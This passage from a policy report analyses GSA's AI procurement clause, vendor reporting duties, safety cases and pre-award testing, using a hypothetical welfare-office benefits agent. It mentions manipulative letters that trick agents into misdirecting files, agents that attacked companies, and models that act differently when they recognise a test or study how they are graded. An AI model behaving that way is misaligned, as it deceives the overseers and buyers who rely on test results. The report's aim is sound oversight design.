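Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* raised two objections that apply even to the milder reading: GSA had not defined "discretionary policies", and developers build many safety mechanisms into a model during training, which makes them hard to separate from its other behavior. For example, a welfare office's vendor might add a filter that stops the agent from obeying instructions hidden in claimants' letters. Under the draft, the office and the vendor could have disagreed about whether the filter was a design safeguard or a discretionary policy.

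The same draft required vendors to report changes that weakened their safety guardrails. GSA evidently wanted to know how strong the safeguards were while keeping the power to override them, which makes sense only if a buyer can judge which safeguards it needs.

### The budget office's guidance

The clause falls under M-25-22, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum on buying AI. OMB issued it in April 2025 to replace one from October 2024. GSA's March draft cited M-25-22, and Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) still cited it as federal policy in late October 2026.

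The memorandum reflects a policy against lock-in, meaning dependence on a vendor that has become too expensive to leave. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* quotes a passage from the memorandum that also directs agencies to make the most of AI developed in the United States. The memorandum exempts national security systems, so it affects GSA's customers much more than the military's use of Claude. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires an AI impact assessment, and GSA's first draft obliged vendors to supply the information an agency needs to complete one.

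A separate executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, said in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* that GSA's later changes reflected how unworkable this requirement was, technically and in a contract. Officials writing a safety requirement would face the same difficulty.

### From March to September

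GSA published a second draft on 17 June 2026. The draft dropped the licence for any lawful purpose, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), and the ban on refusals under vendor policy, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). After more than 75 comments, GSA issued the final text on 28 September. It took effect on 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

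The table compares the main terms across the three versions. It draws on the March text and on summaries of the later versions, including Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

| | March draft | June draft | September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Government's right to use the AI** | Any lawful purpose | Narrower licence | A licence to use the model |
| **Refusals under vendor policy** | Banned | Ban removed | No ban in the published summaries |
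| **Government may suspend use** | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | At any time |
| **Duties on subcontractors** | Vendor answers for every provider of the AI | Depend on four defined roles | Depend on whether they handle government data |
| **Foreign AI** | Banned | Ban removed | Vendor must favour American systems and disclose changes made for foreign governments |
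| **Neutrality** | "Unbiased AI principles" | "Unbiased AI principles" | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |

The September text still overrides any conflicting vendor policy or terms of service, as the law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). But it no longer includes the ban on refusals or the broad licence, so it contains much less that a vendor's limits on use could conflict with. An agency that wants all lawful uses can try to write them into its own order. It would then have the same dispute with the vendor that the Pentagon had, but before the purchase, when it could still choose another vendor.

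The clause is currently a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's regulations that operates as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

### What vendors now have to do

The clause applies when a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots and most agents) is a material feature of what the government is buying, and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It would cover a welfare office's AI benefits agent, but not a vendor's private use of a chatbot to draft its invoices.

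Most of the safety content consists of duties to report. Legal 500 and Will give these deadlines.

| Event | When the vendor must tell the government |
|---|---|
| It plans to add or replace a model | 30 days beforehand |
| A material change weakens safeguards, increases bias or makes the model perform worse | Within 7 days |
| The model's developer announces its retirement | Within 5 business days of the developer's notice |
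| An incident may affect government data | Within 72 hours of discovery, with daily updates until the vendor resolves it |
| The vendor materially violates the clause | Within 72 hours of learning of it |

If a developer retires a model, the vendor must use its best efforts to give the government access to the successor. After an incident, the vendor must preserve the records for 90 days.

Government data remains the government's property, and the vendor may not use it to train or improve models for other purposes unless the contract expressly allows this. The vendor must keep the data separate from other customers' data. It must also keep the data within agreed or federally authorised services unless the contracting officer agrees otherwise.

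A vendor that builds on another company's model remains responsible for complying with the clause. It must use its best efforts to vet subcontractors, and must pass its obligations on to those that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying or operating the system. It may rely on their written assurances and existing audits to show that it has done so. Some terms on foreign ownership and control do not pass down to open-source components.

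The system must also give officials "commercially reasonable means" to oversee it, intervene and trace what it did. For an agent, this includes a summary of the steps it recorded. MeriTalk notes that the system does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

### Reporting a change instead of meeting a standard

The reporting duty depends only on whether a safeguard has become weaker since the vendor delivered it, so nobody has to define how strong it must be. Officials who could not write a standard for the benefits agent can still recognise a decline.

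The duty is easier to enforce if the agency also uses its right under the clause to run its own automated tests for safety and other qualities. For example, an office could send the agent the same 100 manipulative letters every week. If the agent resisted 96 of them in September and only 81 in October, and the vendor had reported no change, the office would have evidence to put to a court without having to prove that 96 was safe enough.

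This works only for hazards that the office already knows how to test. What a vendor must report also depends on the safeguards it started with. A vendor whose agent never had a filter against manipulative letters has nothing to report, while a competitor that built a strong filter and later loosened it slightly may have to file a notice. A buyer that relies on notices alone could therefore receive more of them from the vendor with the stronger filter.

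If an agent decides 3,000 claims a day and an update causes it to get one in 1,000 wrong, a vendor that waits until the seventh day to report the update leaves the office with 21,000 decisions to check, about 21 of them wrong. The vendor must also decide for itself whether a change is "material", which gives it some room not to report a doubtful case.

None of the deadlines above clearly covers a vendor that discovers dangerous behaviour in a model it has not changed. The 72-hour rule covers incidents that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked an uninvolved company. If a government supplier's agents had done the same without touching any government data, the rule would apparently not have required a report. An agency could close this gap by requiring in its own order that the vendor report any serious hazard it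 discovers, whatever the cause.

The rule on subcontractors has a related weakness. GSA accepted the principle, which Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had urged in a comment over the summer, that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That makes sense for privacy, but if a contractor runs a developer's model on its own servers, the developer may never handle government data, and the clause would then pass no duties on to it. The developer is the company most likely to find a flaw in the model. To learn about flaws, the contractor would need its own agreement with the developer, and a small contractor may not have the bargaining power to insist on one.

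### The right to leave

The government may stop using a model at any time and no longer has to point to a performance problem, which helps when an agency suspects a danger it cannot prove. The vendor must also help the agency export its data in open or standard formats and may not impose restrictions that materially impair switching to another service.

Low switching costs can push a vendor to maintain its service even when no customer leaves. If moving to a rival would cost an office 6 million, the vendor can let its service deteriorate by nearly that much before the office has a financial reason to leave. If standard data formats cut that cost to 2 million, the vendor loses most of that freedom. But besides moving its data, the office would still have to retrain its staff and test the new agent, and it might have to process claims by hand in the meantime. If the office cannot work without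 the agent for a week, it also gains little from a right to suspend it.

When the government terminates a contract for cause, the vendor owes at most 25% of the value of the affected order towards the cost of shutting the system down. If the order is worth $8 million and the shutdown costs $5 million, the vendor pays $2 million and the government pays the other $3 million, even though the vendor was at fault.

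The power to suspend without a reason may also discourage good vendors. Fitting safeguards to one office's records could cost a vendor 3 million before it earns anything, and the office could suspend the agent the following month. The test criteria add to this uncertainty because they include "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop she did not know exactly what that meant. A vendor might respond by offering every agency the same standard package, which the buyer was hoping to avoid. The risk would be lower if the government had to pay the vendor when it suspended the agent for reasons unrelated to the vendor's performance.

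Ending the contract can also destroy evidence. The vendor must then permanently delete the government's data and any custom versions of the model, including the adjusted weights and all backups, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. This protects claimants' privacy. But if someone discovers a year later that the agent wrongly refused a rare type of claim, the version that made those decisions may no longer exist, and the 90-day duty to keep records applies only after a security incident. To be able to investigate such a fault, an office has to give the written direction, or take its own copy of the logs and test results, before the vendor starts deleting.

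## Safety cases and tests before award

GSA's clause mainly helps an agency notice problems in a system it already uses. Several proposals would instead require vendors to show that a system is safe before the government signs a contract, either by writing a safety case for the purchase or by passing a review of the underlying model. The buyer would then have more to evaluate at the design stage than a confidently written design document.

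### What a safety case contains

A safety case has three parts. The claim states how safe the system will be, for what use and in what setting. The evidence consists of test results, records and analyses. The argument gives the reasons the evidence supports the claim and the assumptions behind those reasons. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies in aviation and nuclear power already write such cases.

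In an invented example, a vendor claims that manipulative letters will cause a welfare office's AI agent to send one claimant's file to another claimant no more than once in ten years. The office expects 200 such letters a year. The vendor argues that a misdirected file would have to get past two barriers.

| Barrier | Evidence | What the vendor concludes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent resists the letter | 3,000 manipulative letters in testing, none of which worked | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 will work, with 95% confidence |
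| Staff check every outgoing letter | Staff caught 90 of 100 wrong letters planted among ordinary ones | 1 in 10 will get through |

At those rates, a letter fools the agent at most once every five years, and staff miss one in ten of those mistakes. The office can therefore expect at most one wrong release every 50 years, much better than the vendor claimed.

An official who knows little about AI can follow this argument and see where it might be wrong. It assumes that staff catch the mistakes caused by manipulative letters as often as they caught the planted ones. If manipulative letters produce replies that look ordinary, staff may miss nearly all of these mistakes. The office should then expect up to one wrong release every five years, and the claim fails. The 3,000 test letters also contain only the tricks the vendor thought of.

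The office still cannot judge the whole design, but it can ask a tester to check a few specific assumptions.

A vendor may prefer to argue that its model cannot cause the harm. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) accepted this kind of argument in early plans for research on safety cases, because models at the time lacked the abilities needed for risks such as an irreversible loss of human control. The vendor of a benefits agent cannot make this argument, because the agent must be able to open and send files to process claims, so the vendor's case has to rely on safeguards.

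Some of those safeguards lie outside the model. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes a "whole-system approach". In the example, the claim depends on the staff, but a test of the model alone would not cover them.

### Asking for one in a tender

*Safety Cases for Procurement of AI* (Nicolai, 2024) proposes that governments make safety cases part of procurement, and argues that they could do so without changing existing procurement frameworks. The vendor would have to answer the question "How do you know that your system is safe enough?" Officials can ask this without knowing which hazards matter, so it would have helped the city employees who did not know what to ask. The proposal was a four-week course project and includes no trial of the idea.

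American states currently ask for much less than a safety case. Kim and Kesari analysed thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah for the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026). They found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate, while 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. They recommend that states require a fact sheet from every AI vendor before awarding or renewing a contract. A fact sheet takes less work to prepare than a safety case, but the vendor can list its test results without explaining what they prove.

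The median contract among more than 600 that Kim and Kesari examined was worth about $1 million, so a safety case that cost $500,000 would use up half of that. States could share the expense, since one state can already negotiate a contract that others then join. The shared part of the case could cover the model, and each office could add a part about its own staff and records. Kim and Kesari warn that joint purchasing locks many governments into the same terms. An error in a shared safety case would likewise affect many governments.

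*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that standard disclosures would let buyers, auditors and insurers reward safer developers, though it does not claim that markets alone can protect the public. A standard format would make safety cases easier to compare, but it would also make it easier for bidders to copy them from a previous bid.

### A safety review as a condition of federal contracts

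In May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to President Trump about his administration's reported plan to screen frontier models before release. The group suggested, among other measures, that the government award federal contracts only to developers that had completed a pre-release evaluation and received a "greenlight".

The condition would apply to developers that spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the previous 12 months, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. The group preferred to select developers rather than models because a model's abilities also depend on the software around it and how much computing power it uses. Reviewers would start with hacking and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They might later add subjects like deception and self-replication.

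Unlike a safety case, which covers a particular use, this review assesses whether a model is dangerous in general. A model could pass every test for weapons and hacking risks and still send claimants' files to strangers. An agency could make the review a minimum condition, but it would still need evidence about its own use of the system.

A contract condition also has limited force over a developer with many other customers. If a developer earns $20 million a year in profit from federal work but would lose $30 million in other sales by waiting a month for a review, it would do better to give up the federal work. The letter also recommended mandatory reporting under the Defense Production Act and, eventually, a statute.

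Two of its other suggestions would fill gaps in current practice. Developers would report serious incidents even when they had not released the model, which would cover hazards that GSA's 72-hour rule misses. Reviewers would have to recuse themselves if their agency was in litigation or a contract dispute with the developer, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic.

Trump's executive order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking ability. Under the order's terms, this part cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, and the order does not make contracts depend on participation.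 TechTarget suggested that participation might still be an unofficial requirement for government contractors.

A welfare office could learn little from such a review because the benchmarks are classified and, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September, the administration had not published the framework it finished in August. The order also has no recusal rule, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon, so a developer in court with the Pentagon has to trust a Pentagon agency's judgment of its model.

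The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. It proposes adding outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Agencies would still make the final decision.

Others want binding rules. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) set out a federal scheme that would cover a handful of large developers and expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would require the NSA to review models before release and again after substantial modifications, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA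 Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model, so its release would not prove to a buyer that it had passed.

### One way to combine the pieces

The procedure below is original to this report and untested. It assumes that the welfare office has a budget for design work and can find an independent tester.

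1. The office invites short outline bids. Its notice describes the problem, the safeguards it already knows it needs, and every condition on which it will pay for design work. It pays nothing yet, because a fee for applying would attract firms that want only the fee.
2. The office shortlists two or three vendors, preferably ones that build on different underlying models. It pays no fee for selection either, since that would reward a polished outline.
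3. Each vendor writes a safety case and gives a sealed copy to the tester. The case answers a fixed set of questions and then lists any other hazards the vendor has found. The office could pay a fee when the vendors' answers to the fixed questions agree.
4. Each vendor receives its rivals' cases and test copies of their agents, and has three weeks to look for mistakes. The office could promise a payment for every flaw that the tester confirms.
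5. The tester checks the reported flaws and runs its own tests on the assumptions that matter most to each case. The office now pays for the confirmed flaws. It pays nothing for passing a test, because vendors would then prepare their agents for the test instead of the job.
6. The office turns what it has learned into a common list of requirements. It could pay the vendor that first proposed a requirement it adopts.
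7. The vendors submit final bids to meet the common list, and the lowest acceptable bid wins. The winner's reward is the contract, so the office pays no design fee at this stage.

If the office allows four weeks for outlines, eight for safety cases, three for cross-examination, six for testing, two for the common list and four for final bids, the purchase takes 27 weeks. A conventional British tender takes at least 24 weeks, and the version the British government recommends for AI takes only six to ten. A European buyer would also have to plan the common list around the legal limits on changing requirements and get each vendor's consent before sharing that vendor's findings.

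### What each payment would encourage

Paying vendors for each confirmed flaw encourages them to inflate the count. If one weakness in a rival's filter lets through letters in English, Polish and Urdu, the vendor that finds it will want to report it as three flaws. The tester can limit this by counting as one flaw everything that a single repair would fix.

Letting rivals look for flaws in safety cases also gives vendors a reason to write vague ones, because precise claims are easier to disprove than a promise of "robust protection". The office should therefore require a number and a test for every fixed question, and let rivals report unsupported claims as flaws.

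The payment for finding a serious flaw in a rival's agent has to be large enough to make a careful search worthwhile. Suppose every agent has such a flaw, and a careful search costs a vendor 1 million and raises its chance of finding the flaw from 10% to 60%. The payment must then be at least 2 million. If only half of the agents have a flaw, the search raises the chance from 5% to 30%, and the payment must be at least 4 million. Vendors would therefore need a larger payment when fewer agents are flawed. The tester could avoid this by planting faults in the test copies, so that a careful vendor always has something to find.

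Rivals may also agree not to report each other's flaws. If reporting a flaw earns one vendor 1 million but costs the other 3 million in repairs, both are better off when neither reports. In a single purchase, each would be tempted to break the agreement and collect the payment. Vendors that meet in every government tender have more reason to keep it, because a rival can retaliate next time. A third vendor on the shortlist makes the agreement harder to sustain.

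When the office pays for adopted requirements, vendors will propose safeguards that they already have and their rivals lack. Suppose vendor A can supply the agent for 22 million and vendor B for 20 million. In an auction that pays the winner the second-lowest bid, B wins and the office pays 22 million. Now suppose A gets the type of monitoring tool it already has onto the common list and collects 0.5 million for proposing it. B would have to spend 4 million on such a tool, so its cost rises to 24 million. A wins, and the office pays 24.5 million in total, even though it may not have needed the tool.

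The office can reduce this problem by adopting a requirement only after the tester has shown an agent failing without it. This would exclude some useful requirements, since many rare failures are hard to demonstrate. The list should also state what the agent must withstand and let each vendor decide how.

Paying vendors for agreement still rewards stock answers, because the procedure lists unusual findings separately to protect them but vendors can recite their answers to the fixed questions. I would probably drop this payment and use the comparison to direct the tester, who should start where the safety cases disagree because at least one vendor is likely to be wrong there.

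The payment for confirmed flaws seems the safest of the three to start with, because the office pays only for flaws the tester has observed.

### Who can judge the answers

Officials may be unable to tell a good safety case from one that is only well written. In *AI Procurement Checklists*, Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) examined a Canadian directive and a World Economic Forum checklist and talked to officials who had seen them used in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. They concluded that the checklists mainly help experts remember what to check. Without experts, an assessment may depend on whether the vendor's answer is plausible rather than whether it is satisfactory.

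One example is a system that predicts reoffending and is equally accurate for Black and white people. When it is wrong, it labels Black people as high risk and white people as low risk. A vendor could truthfully report equal accuracy, and an official might accept this as proof that the system is fair.

Zick and colleagues also asked a Harvard laboratory to find ways of following the Forum's checklist while defeating its purpose. Most of these methods involved reading a requirement narrowly. A vendor might claim that its model was too complex to explain when a simple one would have worked as well. Or it might report the age and sex of the patients in the data behind a system for prioritising vaccines, but leave out how many had weak immune systems.

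Cross-examination should help, because a rival knows enough to spot such an omission and has a reason to point it out. It helps less when all the vendors share the same habits. The office would still need someone to settle disputes, and the governments Zick and colleagues studied had few such people. Their expert units coped partly because agencies were buying only a few AI systems a year.

The staff check in the example is also weaker than it looks. Zick and colleagues cite research showing that people rely too much on a computer's recommendations. Staff who catch 90% of planted errors in the first week may catch far fewer after a year.

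Some purchases would never reach the stage of safety cases and tests before award. One official described a welfare case-management system that used AI to decide the order in which caseworkers saw claims. The agency had not intended to buy AI, so the system did not go through the AI checks. A city's camera study of parking in a heavily policed neighbourhood was too cheap to require a full tender. Whether a safety case is required should therefore depend on what a system does to people, not on its price or on whether the tender mentions AI.

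Some American cities review AI separately from purchasing, and Johnson and colleagues found that this let employees contact expert reviewers directly. Agencies could also learn from each other's safety cases. The GAO, Congress's audit office, has recommended that four federal agencies systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases, and all four agreed.

### What a test can miss

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how a test's scorer worked, so at least some models pay attention to how they are graded. If the benefits agent is ten times easier to fool in ordinary work than in testing, the expected rate of wrong releases rises from one every 50 years to one every five.

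The tester can check whether the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test by sending 100 obvious test letters and hiding 100 similar ones in a stream of ordinary mail. If the agent resists 99 of the obvious letters but only 90 of the hidden ones, the office should not trust the original result. If it resists 99 of both, the result is reassuring but not conclusive, since the agent might have recognised the hidden letters too.

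A model may also have seen the test questions before. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quotes an executive at Scale AI, a company that builds tests with the US government, as saying that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. The tester should therefore keep some of its letters secret, even from the shortlisted vendors.

Checking only the final result can miss dangerous behaviour. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, gives the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a huge mistake along the way. An agent that assesses benefits claims might also reach the right decision after opening twenty files it had no reason to read. The tester needs a record of every step, and the vendor may be the only one who has it.

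Vendors will have good reason to withhold such records from rivals, because the records may reveal how they built their filters. A rival could copy the method even if it lost the contract. The office could let rivals attack the agent without seeing how it works, and show the methods only to the tester. Rivals would then find fewer flaws, but a strong vendor would be more willing to take part.

Zick and colleagues argue for public transparency because even a very good expert may miss errors. However, a fraudster could also learn from a published safety case which letters to try. The office could publish the claims and the flaws that vendors had repaired, and keep the test letters and filter designs confidential.

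Even a good result becomes less reliable with time. If the vendor updates its model every month and each update has a 10% chance of breaking an assumption in the safety case, there is a 72% chance that at least one update will do so within a year. Zick and colleagues add that a system needs new checks when the incoming data change, even if the model has not. For example, a new benefit could bring a welfare office claimants whose letters look nothing like the ones in the test.

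A vendor should state in the safety case which changes would invalidate it, and the contract should require new tests after any such change. GSA's clause gives agencies 30 days' notice before a vendor adds or replaces a model. An office that needs six weeks to test a model would have to negotiate a longer notice period.

### What public testers can do for a buyer

The American government has begun to help agencies test the AI they buy. In March 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA) evaluate models on USAi, a platform where agencies can try AI systems before buying them. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes plans for methods to assess models before deployment and tools to measure their performance afterwards. GSA says the work will also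 include hands-on testing in real federal workflows, and guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

*GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June and that GSA planned to add 16 by the end of the year. A welfare office could use such a platform to compare models on sample letters. The office would still need experts to choose the tests and interpret the results. A trial of a general model also does not test the finished agent with its filters, records and staff.

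CAISI also tests frontier models directly. In May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for national security evaluations before deployment, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The centre also helped Scale AI develop a chemistry benchmark of 600 questions, which Scale has run on about 30 models. Evaluators can run a fixed set of questions on many models quickly, but they cannot learn from the results how an agent will treat a claimant.

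The centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is poorly placed to do much more. The Associated Press reported in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press also reported that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

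The executive order and Gottheimer's bill both limit the government to 30 days for examining a model before release, but that limit is not evidence of how long a thorough test of a particular agent would take.

By a rough calculation, the centre could handle few purchases. If it spent its whole budget on testers who cost $250,000 a year each, it could employ 40 people, or ten teams of four. If each test took six weeks, the teams could complete about 80 tests a year, enough for some 26 purchases with three shortlisted vendors each. That is roughly one purchase a year for each agency that was using USAi in June, and it would leave no time for the centre's own research or for examining frontier models.

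For now, a welfare office that wanted this much testing would probably have to hire a tester itself. The federally funded research centres are plausible candidates, but their agreements with government sponsors restrict outside work, so a state office might not be able to hire them.
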